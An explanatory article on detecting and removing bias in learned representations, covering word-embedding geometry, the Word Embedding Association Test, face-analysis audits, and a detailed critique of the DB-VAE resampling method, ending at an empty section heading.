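# Finding and removing bias in learned representations: latent-structure detection and the debate over debiasing word embeddings

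## Word vectors, autoencoders and what bias means in a learned representation

A learned representation is a list of numbers that a machine-learning model computes for a word, a photograph or some other input, and then uses in place of the input. The model learns from examples how to compute these numbers. Inputs that resemble each other in the training data end up with similar lists, so a program that has learned something about one word can apply it to words with similar lists. If the training text mostly places women in some occupations and men in others, or the training photographs show few people with dark skin, the representations will partly reflect that social bias.

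Two lines of research try to use those traces. *Uncovering and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias through Learned Latent Structure* (Amini, Soleimany and colleagues, 2019) used a generative model to look for under-represented kinds of example in a training set, so that a classifier could be trained on more of them. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) found a direction in a space of word representations that tracks gender, and removed it from the representations of words such as "receptionist". Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg objected in 2019 that removing the direction hides the bias but leaves it in place. Following either line of research requires a little geometry and probability.

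### How words become vectors

A word embedding gives each word in a vocabulary a vector, an ordered list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in space. The idea goes back to the 1950s, when linguists such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth observed that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates this with the word "ongchoi". A reader who doesn't know the word but reads that ongchoi is sautéed with garlic and served over rice will guess that it is a leafy green, because spinach and chard are described in similar ways.

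The simplest way to build a vector for a word is to count how often every other word appears near it, say within four words on either side. These counts form the vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and consists mostly of zeros. The embeddings in the debiasing debate are much shorter, usually 300 numbers per word, and are learned through a prediction task.

The best-known training method, skip-gram with negative sampling, comes from *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) and is part of a software package called word2vec. Every word starts with a random vector. The program then moves through the text, pairing each word with words near it and with a few drawn at random from the vocabulary. It might pair "apricot" with "jam", which appears nearby, and with "Tolstoy", drawn at random. For each pair it computes a probability that the two words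 are true neighbours, which is higher the more closely their vectors agree. It then shifts the vectors slightly, so that "apricot" moves towards "jam" and away from "Tolstoy". After training, only the vectors are kept. GloVe, the other embedding that recurs in this literature, reaches a similar result using counts of how often words occur together across the whole corpus.

Two words can therefore end up close together without often appearing side by side, as long as they appear near similar words. For example, Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", because writers tend not to state the gender they expect. Counting these pairs would suggest that nursing is a male occupation, but the embedding places "nurse" nearer to the female words because it also reflects the other words that appear around "nurse".

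### Angles and projections

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, and dividing a vector by its length gives a unit vector, which has length 1 and keeps only the direction. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by both their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

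Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Frequent words tend to have longer vectors, so they would look similar to everything if we didn't divide by the lengths. Bolukbasi and colleagues scale every word vector to unit length at the start, which makes cosine similarity equal to the dot product.

The component of a vector w along a unit vector g is w · g, which measures how much of w lies in that direction. The projection of w onto g is that number times g. For example, in an invented two-dimensional embedding, "she" is (0.6, 0.8), "he" is (−0.6, 0.8) and "nurse" is (0.28, 0.96), all of length 1. The similarity of "nurse" to "she" is 0.28 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.8 = 0.936, and its similarity to "he" is 0.600. Subtracting "he" from "she" gives (1.2, 0), which scales to the unit vector (1, 0), the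 gender direction. The component of "nurse" along this direction is 0.28. Removing it leaves (0, 0.96), which has a cosine of 0.8 with both "she" and "he". Removing this component is the core of hard debiasing, the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues.

The difference between two word vectors can carry meaning, which came as a surprise. In a trained embedding, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", and "Paris" minus "France" plus "Italy" lands near "Rome". Jurafsky and Martin caution that the nearest word to the computed point is usually one of the three inputs or a variant of one, so programs have to exclude those words. They also note that the method works much better for capitals and word endings than for many other relations.

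### The variational autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses an input, such as a photograph of a face, into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the photograph from that list. These numbers are latent variables, which are quantities the model infers from the data without anyone labelling them, such as the pose of the face. In an ordinary autoencoder, the lists can form isolated clusters with large empty regions between them, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains, and distances between lists are then hard to interpret.

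The variational autoencoder, or VAE, puts the latent space in order by treating it as a matter of probability. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, give an expanded account of the model they had presented some years earlier. For each input the encoder now produces a mean μ and a spread σ for every latent variable. The program draws a value at random from the bell curve that these two numbers define, and the decoder rebuilds the input from the drawn values. Training adjusts both networks to make the following quantity as large as possible:

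average of log p(x | z) − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

Here x is the input and z stands for the latent values. The term log p(x | z) is large when the decoder, given z, assigns a high probability to the original input, so it rewards faithful rebuilding. Under a common assumption about noise it amounts to making the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image small. The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. In this formula it compares the encoder's bell curve for this input, q(z | x), with a standard bell curve of mean 0 and spread 1, p(z). For a single latent variable it works out as

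½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

which is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and grows when the encoder pushes an input far from the centre or pins it down too exactly.

The two aims conflict. With rebuilding alone, the encoder could place each photograph far from all the others. The KL term alone would give every photograph the same curve, leaving the decoder no information about which one to rebuild. Combining them produces a fairly continuous space in which some latent values can meaningfully be called common and others rare. The DB-VAE, the debiasing model of Amini and colleagues, uses this distinction to sample training examples more often when their latent values are rare.

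VAEs are well suited to a search for rare examples. Kingma and Welling contrast them with generative adversarial networks, which produce better-looking images but tend to miss parts of the data altogether, and those parts could include the rare examples. However, VAE training doesn't specify which latent variable should follow pose, lighting or skin tone, and *Generative Modeling* (2025) notes that the bell curve is a modelling convention. Researchers therefore have to check whether a rare latent value corresponds to a social group or to something incidental, such as an unusual hat.

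### What "bias" refers to

In machine learning, "bias" can simply mean prior information, which any system needs to act sensibly. The disputes over learned representations concern three narrower meanings, and writers on the subject easily shift from one to another.

Bias can mean that a group is scarce in the training data, that a model makes more errors on one group than on another, or that a representation links a group with a stereotype, as when the vector for "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he". In their review, *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Sun, Gaut and colleagues (2019) make similar distinctions, which they call under-representation, recognition and stereotyping, and add a category for derogatory language. One of their examples shows how these biases can occur together. Suppose that an image-captioning program recognises women less well than men when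 the person pictured is sitting at a computer, which is a difference in error rates. If this happens because the program associates computers with men, the program is also stereotyping. If the mistake recurs over many images, the captions will contain too few women.

But these kinds of bias need not occur together, so correcting one may not correct the others. A corpus could contain "she" as often as "he" and still surround the two words with different occupations, in which case equal counts would not remove the stereotype. A model may also perform well on a group that is rare in its data and badly on a common one whose photographs are poor.

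Amini and colleagues address scarcity by showing a classifier more of the rare examples, in the hope of evening out its errors. Bolukbasi and colleagues address stereotype. Their method changes the word vectors but not the training text, so any benefit to people comes through systems that use the vectors. Whether critics are right that a debiasing method has failed depends on which of these meanings of bias they measured.

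### The Word Embedding Association Test

The most common measure of stereotypes in word vectors comes from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words as fast as they can using two keys, and they respond faster when one key serves for two ideas they already associate, such as flowers and pleasantness. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) adapted this test to word vectors. Their version, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), uses cosine similarity instead of reaction time.

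The test compares two equally large groups of target words, X and Y, by how closely they relate to two groups of attribute words, A and B. For a single word w, the association score is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

In the two-dimensional example above, with "she" as the only word in A and "he" as the only word in B, "nurse" scores 0.936 − 0.600 = 0.336. That is its component along the gender direction, 0.28, times the length of the difference between "she" and "he", 1.2. The same holds in general for unit vectors: the score is the dot product of w with the average A vector minus the average B vector. WEAT and the gender direction are thus close relatives. The statistic for the whole test adds up the scores on each side and takes the difference:

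s(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over X − sum of s(y, A, B) over Y

A permutation test checks whether the result could be due to chance. It pools the target words and divides them into two equal halves in every possible way. The p-value is the share of these divisions that give a larger statistic than the original division. The formula reshuffles the target words, although the prose describes a permutation of the attribute words. Two sets of eight words allow 12,870 divisions. In practice, Caliskan and colleagues drew 100,000 random divisions and fitted a normal curve to the results, according to the supplementary materials for *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019). The effect size d is the mean score over X minus the mean score over Y, divided by the standard deviation of the scores over all the target words. It cannot exceed 2, and comes near 2 only when the two sets'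 scores hardly overlap.

Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on pretrained GloVe vectors, built from 840 billion words of web text, and repeated it on word2vec vectors built from Google News. The three gender tests used eight words in each set.

| Target words | Attribute words | d, GloVe | p, GloVe | d, word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female names | Career and family | 1.81 | 0.001 | 1.89 |
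| Mathematics and arts | Male and female terms | 1.06 | 0.018 | 0.97 |
| Science and arts | Male and female terms | 1.24 | 0.01 | 1.24 |

Male names lie closer to words like "salary" and "office", and female names to words like "wedding" and "home". The separation is close to the largest that the measure allows. The pattern appears with two algorithms and two bodies of text, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one algorithm or one text. The numbers cannot be compared directly with those from human subjects, because the "subjects" here are words, and a p-value applies only to the words on the list.

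In the same paper, Caliskan and colleagues computed a similar score for 50 occupation words and found a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women who held those jobs in the United States in 2015. For first names given to both men and women, the correlation with census figures was 0.84. This complicates any plan to delete such associations, because what some readers would call a stereotype is also a fairly accurate record of who does what work. Removing it removes information, although keeping it can still do harm in a program that ranks job applicants. Caliskan and colleagues recommended stating explicitly what behaviour is acceptable in a system that learns from language.

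### Bias in the vectors and bias in their use

WEAT is an intrinsic measure, which examines only the vectors, while an extrinsic measure examines the output of a system that uses them. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) gives the example of a difference between gender groups in the rate of false negatives, which are cases a system should have caught but missed. Intrinsic measures are easy to compute and need no application. Extrinsic measures come closer to what happens to people, but they must be designed carefully. Sun and colleagues imagine a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to. It links women to "secretary" correctly 60% of the time and men only 20%, and for "doctor" the figures are reversed. The program is plainly biased, even though its average accuracy is the same for both genders.

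The distinction also applies to images, where the rarity of a face's latent values is a property of the representation, while how often a face detector misses that person depends on how the representation is used. In both lines of research, bias first appears in the learned space, and the shared question is whether seeing it there is enough to find and remove it. For faces, the rare regions of the latent space would have to contain the people on whom the model fails. For words, removing the visible component would have to leave nothing from which a later system could recover the stereotype.

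## The case that a generative model can find under-represented groups without labels

Amini and colleagues started from evidence that face-analysis software fails far more often on some people than on others. The best-known evidence comes from a project that Joy Buolamwini began in 2016 as her master's thesis at MIT, after she had struggled with face detection systems herself, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*.

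### The disparities behind the work

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) first examined two collections of photographs that researchers used to test such software. They sorted the people in them by the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to divide skin into six types. People with the three lighter types made up 79.6% of one collection, IJB-A, and 86.2% of the other, Adience. Only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A were dark-skinned women, so a program could misclassify all of them and still score above 95%.

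They therefore built their own test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. It contains official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament, and the African and Nordic populations lie towards opposite ends of the skin-type scale. A dermatologist assigned the final skin types. The set is 21.3% darker-skinned women, 25.0% darker-skinned men, 23.3% lighter-skinned women and 30.3% lighter-skinned men. Most members face the camera in even light, which makes the portraits easier for software than everyday photographs.

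In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through three commercial programs that label a face as female or male. The error rates differed widely between groups.

| Company | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A customer who saw only the overall accuracy, between 87.9% and 93.7%, would not have known this. Picture quality can't be the whole explanation. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison on the South African portraits alone, which have consistent pose and lighting and show people of both lighter and darker skin. There Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. A shortage of dark-skinned women in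 the training data remained a plausible guess, but the companies had not said what data they used. Skin colour itself may not have been the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that it might go along with facial shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the training data.

In response to the publicity, the companies updated their systems and substantially narrowed the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women, according to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026). *Saving Face* (2020) put the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups in gender classification at 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon, both of which had faced public audits on that task. The gap for Clarifai was 19.10 points. Microsoft and Amazon still showed large gaps on other tasks, which suggests that companies mainly fix the problems that auditors measure.

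Much of the auditing now concerns face recognition, where a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested hundreds of these programs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that the best of them, as of March 2025, wrongly matched West African women over 65 about 358 times as often as Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Ratios between such narrow groups are noisy, and the chief scientist of one leading company says the difference between racial groups in practice is a factor of about 1.5. As of March 2026, at least nine wrongful arrests, mostly of Black people, had been documented in the United States after false matches.

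NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists under-representation in the training images as one possible cause of false matches. The shortage of darker-skinned faces that Amini and colleagues set out to correct in 2019 persists. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) ran an automatic skin-tone classifier over several widely used face datasets and found none with a significant share of the five darkest tones on a ten-tone scale.

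### Why not simply label the faces?

An obvious remedy is to label the training photographs by group and even out the numbers. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Microsoft quickly improved its results on Black women by balancing its datasets.

Amini and colleagues objected to labelling sensitive features by hand for two reasons. Annotating every such feature in hundreds of thousands of photographs takes a great deal of time, and the choice of which features count as sensitive is itself open to human bias. MIT Introduction to Deep Learning's *Debiasing Facial Detection Systems* (2026), a laboratory exercise that teaches the method, adds the practical point that people can only label the imbalances they think of. They may remember race and gender but forget hats, glasses or the angle of the head.

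The BUPT-Balancedface dataset includes equal numbers of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces. The Federation of American Scientists describes a later analysis which found that the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger in the frame. A model that learns for itself how the photographs vary might pick up this difference, which no racial label would have recorded.

Amini and colleagues saw shortcomings in the existing methods for correcting unbalanced data. Standard resampling balances classes, such as faces and non-faces, but doesn't address variety within a class. Some researchers had used generative models to create fairer artificial datasets, but Amini and colleagues preferred to keep real photographs. Others had clustered the data before training and picked examples from each cluster, which doesn't extend well to images. The DB-VAE instead samples some of the existing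 photographs more often than others, and adjusts how often it samples each one during training.

The method aims to spread the training examples within the class of faces roughly evenly over the latent variables. If the detector has trained as much on dark faces as on light ones, its accuracy should stay the same when skin tone changes from one extreme to the other.

### How the DB-VAE works

The DB-VAE starts from an ordinary face detector, which passes a 64 by 64 colour image through four layers of learned filters and two further layers to produce one number, the probability that the image shows a face. The DB-VAE widens the last layer so that the network produces 2k + 1 numbers: the face probability, plus a mean and a spread for each of k latent variables. The network then serves as both a face detector and the encoder of a variational autoencoder. A decoder that mirrors the encoder completes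 the autoencoder.

Training makes the following total as small as possible:

total loss = c₁ × classification loss + c₂ × reconstruction loss + c₃ × KL loss

The classification loss is log(1/p), where p is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. It is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1, so it is largest for confident mistakes. The reconstruction and KL losses are the same as in an ordinary VAE. The constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ weight the three losses. Only the classification loss uses labels, and the only labels are "face" and "not a face".

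A neural network learns by passing corrections, known as gradients, backwards from the loss through its layers. Half of the training images show no face, and for these the program blocks the corrections that come from the decoder and the latent variables, so the images only help the encoder to tell faces from other things. Otherwise, the latent variables would also have to describe the animals and objects in these images, and a rare value might then have little to do with faces.

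At the start of each epoch, meaning each round of training on as many examples as the dataset contains, the program works out new sampling probabilities. It passes all the training faces through the encoder and records their latent values. For each latent variable it then makes a histogram, which divides the range of values into bins and gives the share of faces in each bin. Writing Qᵢ for the share of faces that fall in the same bin as face x on latent variable i, the probability of drawing x is

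W(x) ∝ ∏ᵢ 1 / (Qᵢ + α)

The program multiplies the fractions for all the latent variables together (∏), then rescales the results so that the probabilities of all the faces add up to 1 (∝). A face in a crowded bin gets a small fraction, and a face in a nearly empty bin gets a large one. The user chooses α, which sets the strength of the debiasing. When α is much larger than every Qᵢ, all faces are nearly equally likely, as in normal training. As α approaches zero, the program compensates fully for the differences between bins.

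A single joint histogram over all the latent variables would describe the data more faithfully, but no dataset could fill it. With ten bins for each of 100 latent variables, as in the MIT exercise, it would have 10¹⁰⁰ cells for 160,000 training faces. Separate histograms need only 1,000 bins, but with them the program can overlook a rare combination of common features. Suppose that half the faces have dark skin and half wear hats, but only 2% have both, and that one latent variable encodes skin and another encodes hats. Each of the two histograms then splits the faces evenly, so a dark-skinned person in a hat gets no more weight than anyone else. The KL loss makes this less likely because it pushes the latent variables towards independence, but it doesn't rule it out. The limitation matters because *Gender Shades* found the worst errors in a combination, dark skin and female gender.

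### A worked example

Imagine one latent variable with two bins, the first holding 95% of the faces and the second 5%. At α = 0.1, a rare face has weight 1/(0.05 + 0.1) = 6.67 and a common face 1/(0.95 + 0.1) = 0.95, so the program is seven times as likely to draw any given rare face as any given common one. To find the rare faces' share of a batch, multiply each weight by the size of its group:

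(0.05 × 6.67) / (0.05 × 6.67 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.27

The rare faces go from 5% of what the detector trains on to about 27%. Smaller values of α take them close to half.

| α | Weight of a rare face relative to a common one | Rare faces' share of a batch |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 1 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 27% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 34% |
| 0.01 | 16 | 46% |
| 0.001 | 18.6 | 49.5% |

The relative weight cannot exceed 19, the ratio of 95 to 5, so lowering the value from 0.01 to 0.001 changes little here. The same reduction would make a difference for a much rarer group.

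With several latent variables, the weights multiply. At α = 0.01, a face that is rare in this way on two variables is 16 × 16 = 256 times as likely to appear as a face that is common on both. With 100 variables, a few very unusual photographs could dominate the batches. Unlike the paper, the code in the MIT exercise keeps only the largest of a face's weights instead of multiplying them.

Resampling trains the detector on rare faces more often, but it cannot add people who are not in the data. If 5% of 160,000 training faces are rare, an epoch of 160,000 draws at α = 0.001 would use each of those 8,000 photographs about ten times and each common one about once in two epochs.

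### The experiment on parliamentarians

Amini and colleagues trained their models on 200,000 faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and 200,000 images without people from ImageNet, a large general collection, setting aside a fifth of the images for validation. They compared a standard detector with DB-VAEs at four values of α, and trained every model from scratch five times. They tested the models on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, whose 1,270 portraits fall into four groups by gender and skin type. The companies' programs had to classify faces as female or male, while these models only had to detect whether an image contained a face.

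Before testing accuracy, Amini and colleagues examined the training faces with the lowest and highest sampling probabilities. The ten lowest looked alike, with similar skin tone, hair colour and backgrounds, and a forward gaze. The ten highest included headwear, glasses, tilted heads, shadows and darker skin. They also changed one latent variable at a time and decoded the results into images. Some variables altered skin tone, while others altered hair, the direction the face pointed, or apparent gender or age. The model had therefore learned something about skin tone without skin-tone labels, which is the most direct support for the claim that such labels are unnecessary. However, ten faces inspected by hand are a small sample, and dark skin was only one of several features that made a face rare.

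The results on the parliamentarians improved steadily as α fell. The variance is between the accuracies of the four groups. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to read because it is in percentage points.

| Model | Mean accuracy (%) | Variance across groups | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 95.13 | 28.84 | 5.4 |
| α = 0.1 | 95.84 | 25.43 | 5.0 |
| α = 0.05 | 96.47 | 18.08 | 4.3 |
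| α = 0.01 | 97.13 | 9.49 | 3.1 |
| α = 0.001 | 97.36 | 9.43 | 3.1 |

The share of missed faces fell by nearly half, from 4.87% to 2.64%, and the gaps between groups shrank. Accuracy improved most on dark-skinned men and hardly changed on light-skinned men, for whom it was already highest. This is an advantage of the method, since training a detector less on common faces might be expected to make it worse at detecting them.

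The steady trend is stronger evidence than the comparison between the first and last rows. The standard detector has no decoder or latent variables, so some of its disadvantage could come from the network's design rather than sampling. The four DB-VAEs share one design and differ only in α, and the variance falls from 25.43 to 9.43 across them. Almost all of that fall has happened by α = 0.01, which fits the arithmetic of the worked example.

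The detectors were less accurate on dark-skinned men than on light-skinned men at every setting. Amini and colleagues attributed this to the small number of dark-skinned men in CelebA and suggested that a larger training set might help. The explanation is reasonable, because repeating the same few photographs is a poor substitute for adding more people. But scarcity doesn't explain the whole pattern, since the detectors did best on light-skinned men even though, according to the MIT exercise, most of the faces in CelebA belong to light-skinned women.

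### What the accuracy figures leave out

The accuracy figures in the table are detection rates, the share of portraits in which the model detected a face. Amini and colleagues call them precision, or positive predictive value, which is the share of a detector's positive results that are correct. Every picture in the benchmark contains a face, so every positive result is correct, and any model that detected at least one face would have a precision of 100%.

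The test does not measure false alarms. The program cuts each portrait into overlapping patches of various sizes and counts a success if the classifier reports a face in any of them, even if that patch shows only curtain. If training on odd, shadowy faces had simply made the detector more likely to report a face anywhere, its detection rates would have risen and the gaps between the four groups would have shrunk as the rates approached 100%, which is the pattern in the table. The validation images include non-faces, and Amini and colleagues plotted accuracy on them during training, but a single accuracy figure mixes missed faces with false alarms. A fairer test would have held the false-alarm rate constant and then compared the groups.

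The paper also defines bias in one way and measures it in another. By its formal definition, a classifier f is fair with respect to the latent features z if

f(x) = f(x, z)

meaning that its decision on image x stays the same when it also receives the sensitive features as input. The experiment never gives a detector these extra inputs. It measures the variance in accuracy across groups, which the paper introduces separately, and the two can disagree. Imagine a detector that looks only for contrast between eyes and cheeks and ignores anything else it receives about skin tone. It is fair by the definition, even if it misses many more dark faces in dim light. Equal accuracy is closer to what the people in the photographs would care about, so the measurement is the better of the two. The definition has nonetheless survived, in the MIT exercise and in slides by Amini (2022), in *End-to-end Robust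 and Trustworthy AI Solutions*.

Measuring the variance requires labels for skin type and gender, so the method removes the need for these labels only in training. That still greatly reduces the labelling work, because a dermatologist can label 1,270 test portraits instead of 200,000 celebrity photos. But a developer who skipped the labelled test could not tell whether the resampling had helped the people it was meant to help.

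### Use since 2019

The method's most visible use has been in teaching. The 2026 edition of MIT's introductory deep-learning course still includes a lab in which students build a DB-VAE and compare it with a standard detector on the same four groups. According to the instructions, the debiased model "may or may not perform well" with the initial settings. Students also consider whether there are applications in which they would not want to debias.

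Kandge, Kandge and colleagues (2022), in *De-biasing a Facial Detection System Using VAE*, rebuilt the method and tested it on the parliamentarians. They trained one model on about 110,000 images from the MIT course and another on about 300,000 they had assembled themselves. The DB-VAE did better than their standard network in all four groups with both datasets, but the differences between groups almost vanished only with the larger one. Kandge and colleagues attributed this to the amount of data, although they had also changed the network. Their overall accuracies were about 71% and 79%, far below the 97% that Amini and colleagues reported, so the rebuilt version supports the direction of the original result but not its size.

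*Capsa* (Lolla, Elistratov and colleagues, 2023), which Amini co-wrote, presents software from the company Themis AI that applies this idea. The tool converts an existing neural network into one that returns risk estimates with each prediction. One of these estimates measures how well the training data represent the input, using the same kind of latent histograms as the DB-VAE. The tool can also be used on data other than faces, such as driving data, where straight roads in sunshine without traffic are over-represented. An earlier exercise, *Mitigating Bias and Uncertainty in Facial Detection Systems* (MIT Introduction to Deep Learning, 2023), had students use Capsa to score how well the data represent each face and asked them what the limitations of this scoring might be. Students then resampled CelebA by the inverse of the score.

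Lolla and colleagues also checked whether rare faces are harder to detect. On CelebA, accuracy rose with how well the data represented a face, as the method requires. Darker skin was common among the least represented faces, as were dim lighting and heads turned away from the camera. These features can occur in the same photograph, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Capsa also estimates how uncertain the model is about an image, and the faces with the highest uncertainty were not always rare. Many had coloured lighting, masks, sunglasses or hats, which hide information a detector needs even if it has trained on many such pictures.

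## Whether rare regions of the latent space match the groups that suffer errors

The DB-VAE draws rare faces more often because Amini and colleagues expect a detector to fail on kinds of face it has seldom trained on. But it computes rarity from the latent values alone, without using the detector's mistakes, and those mistakes also depend on the task and on the features the detector relies on. Resampling can therefore repeat rare faces that the detector already handles well, or pass over common ones that it misses.

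### Rare features and failing groups

A rare latent value may stand for sunglasses or odd lighting rather than a social group, but a detector should find people in sunglasses too. Sampling sunglasses more often also doesn't reduce the share of dark-skinned faces, as long as the program multiplies the weights for the different latent variables. Suppose that dark skin, sunglasses and harsh side lighting each occur independently in 5% of the faces, and that each has its own latent variable. At α = 0.01, each feature rises to about 46% of a batch, as it would if it were the only one.

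Resampling changes which dark-skinned faces the detector trains on. About 10% of them have sunglasses or harsh lighting in the data, compared with about 70% in the batch. Ordinary portraits of dark-skinned people rise from 4.5% of the data to about 13% of the batch, a much smaller gain than the 46% share for all dark-skinned faces suggests. The rule in the MIT exercise, which keeps only a face's largest weight, gives dark-skinned faces only a quarter of the batch in this example, but nine in ten of them are ordinary portraits.

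The objection that a model can fail on people who aren't rare is harder to answer. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon et al., 2020) distinguishes two reasons why a classifier does badly on part of a class. One is imbalance, where training does little to reduce errors on a small group because the group hardly affects the average error. The other is inherent hardness, where some examples resemble the opposite class so closely that no model does well on them.

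Their skin-cancer experiment shows that a model can do worse on a fairly common group. The model separated malignant from benign lesions with a score of 0.957, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. About half of the benign photographs contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. The score fell to 0.922 on lesions without a patch and to 0.875 on those that had needed a biopsy. The biopsied lesions made up nearly a quarter of the benign images, so a search for rare examples would probably not have picked them out. Training with the true group labels left both scores practically unchanged, which suggests that no reweighting would have helped much.

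Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, surveyed reported failures and sorted the causes into three types: rare groups, misleading correlations and wrong labels. As an example of a misleading correlation, they describe models trained to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. The models learned to detect the chest drain that doctors use to treat the condition, and so missed patients who had no drain, for whom a missed diagnosis is most dangerous. The DB-VAE's sampling weights address only rarity, and do not depend on whether a feature correlates with the correct answer in the training data.

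### Rare combinations and duplicated variables

Using a separate histogram for each latent variable can miss rare combinations of values, and these combinations can be whole demographic groups. Suppose light-skinned men and dark-skinned women each make up 45% of the faces in a dataset, while light-skinned women and dark-skinned men make up 5% each. Half of the faces are then light-skinned, and half are men. If one latent variable encodes skin tone and another gender, both histograms are even, every face gets the same weight, and the two small groups together stay at 10% of the batch. A joint histogram with four cells would raise them to 46% at α = 0.01.

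A good reply is that separate histograms lose no information when the latent variables are statistically independent, because multiplying them gives the joint histogram. In the example, skin tone and gender are strongly correlated, so the KL loss discourages an encoder from giving each its own variable. The encoder could instead use one variable for skin tone and another for whether the combination of skin tone and gender is common. These two variables are independent. The second splits the faces 90 to 10, so its histogram would expose the small groups.

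The protection this gives depends on how independent the variables become. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, tested six variants of the VAE whose training puts extra pressure on the latent variables. Values drawn at random from the encoder's bell curves were largely uncorrelated, but the means of those curves were correlated, and for most variants this correlation grew as the pressure increased. Amini and colleagues' algorithm builds its histograms from drawn values rather than means, which is the better choice on this evidence.

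The opposite problem arises when two latent variables encode the same thing. In the earlier example of a single feature that 5% of the faces have, the rare faces filled 46% of the batch at α = 0.01. If a second variable duplicates the first, the program counts the factor of 16 twice, which makes it 256, and the rare faces' share becomes

(0.05 × 256) / (0.05 × 256 + 0.95) ≈ 0.93

The rare faces now take up 93% of the batch, although the user set α to reach an even split. Keeping only the largest weight avoids this, because a duplicate variable then adds nothing, but it does not help with rare combinations. The KL loss also discourages duplicates, since each variable that carries information adds to the loss. But with 100 latent variables, some overlap is likely, and the sampling formula does not correct for it.

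### Why the latent variables are not unique

In Amini and colleagues' model, one latent variable happened to vary with skin tone. Locatello and colleagues proved that learning from unlabelled data cannot guarantee such a match without assumptions about both the model and the data.

The case of two variables shows why. Suppose that z₁ encodes skin tone and z₂ encodes lighting, and that each follows the standard bell curve independently of the other. Their joint density is proportional to

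exp( −(z₁² + z₂²) / 2 )

which depends only on the distance from the centre. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees to get two new variables:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2  and  u₂ = (z₂ − z₁) / √2

Since u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², the new variables follow the same distribution as the old ones. A decoder that first rotates the axes back will produce the same images with the same probabilities. But u₁ and u₂ each mix skin tone with lighting, and no number of photographs is enough to tell which model has the "right" variables. The theorem extends this to any distribution with independent latent variables. Infinitely many transformations leave such a distribution unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one.

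A rotation need not change the sampling weights much. Take a face with extreme skin tone and average lighting, at z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 0. If α is close to zero, its weight is e^4.5, or about 90 times that of a face at the centre. After the rotation, the face lies about 2.1 from the centre on both axes, so each variable contributes a factor of about 9.5, and their product is still about 90. If only the largest weight were kept, the rotation would reduce the face's weight from 90 to 9.5. Multiplying is therefore safer against rotation, although taking the largest weight is safer against duplicates.

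Besides rotating the latent space, an encoder can vary where it places each face. The KL loss pushes the latent values of all the faces, taken together, towards a bell curve, but it doesn't fix each face's position on the curve. A group that makes up 5% of the faces could fill one tail or a thin slice near the centre, where its members would get less weight than average. The central slice is unlikely in practice for a graded feature such as skin tone. Because of the random draws, an encoder does better when it places similar images next to each other, so skin tone will tend to run in order along some direction, with the darkest and the palest faces at the ends.

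Locatello and colleagues similarly allow that, although their theorem covers arbitrary data, real images may have structure that a well-chosen model can exploit. They tested this by training more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images, such as shapes and cars, for which the true features were known. The random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method. Some models separated the features well, but the researchers found no way to identify those models without labels. So if a variable follows skin tone in one trained DB-VAE, that doesn't show that the next will have such a variable.

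In *Toward responsible face datasets*, Rahimi, Ecabert and Marcel (2023) set out to generate faces from chosen demographic groups with StyleGAN, an image generator whose latent variables do not each control a single demographic feature. To separate the groups, they also trained an autoencoder on photographs with labels for characteristics such as gender and race.

### Two tests on other tasks

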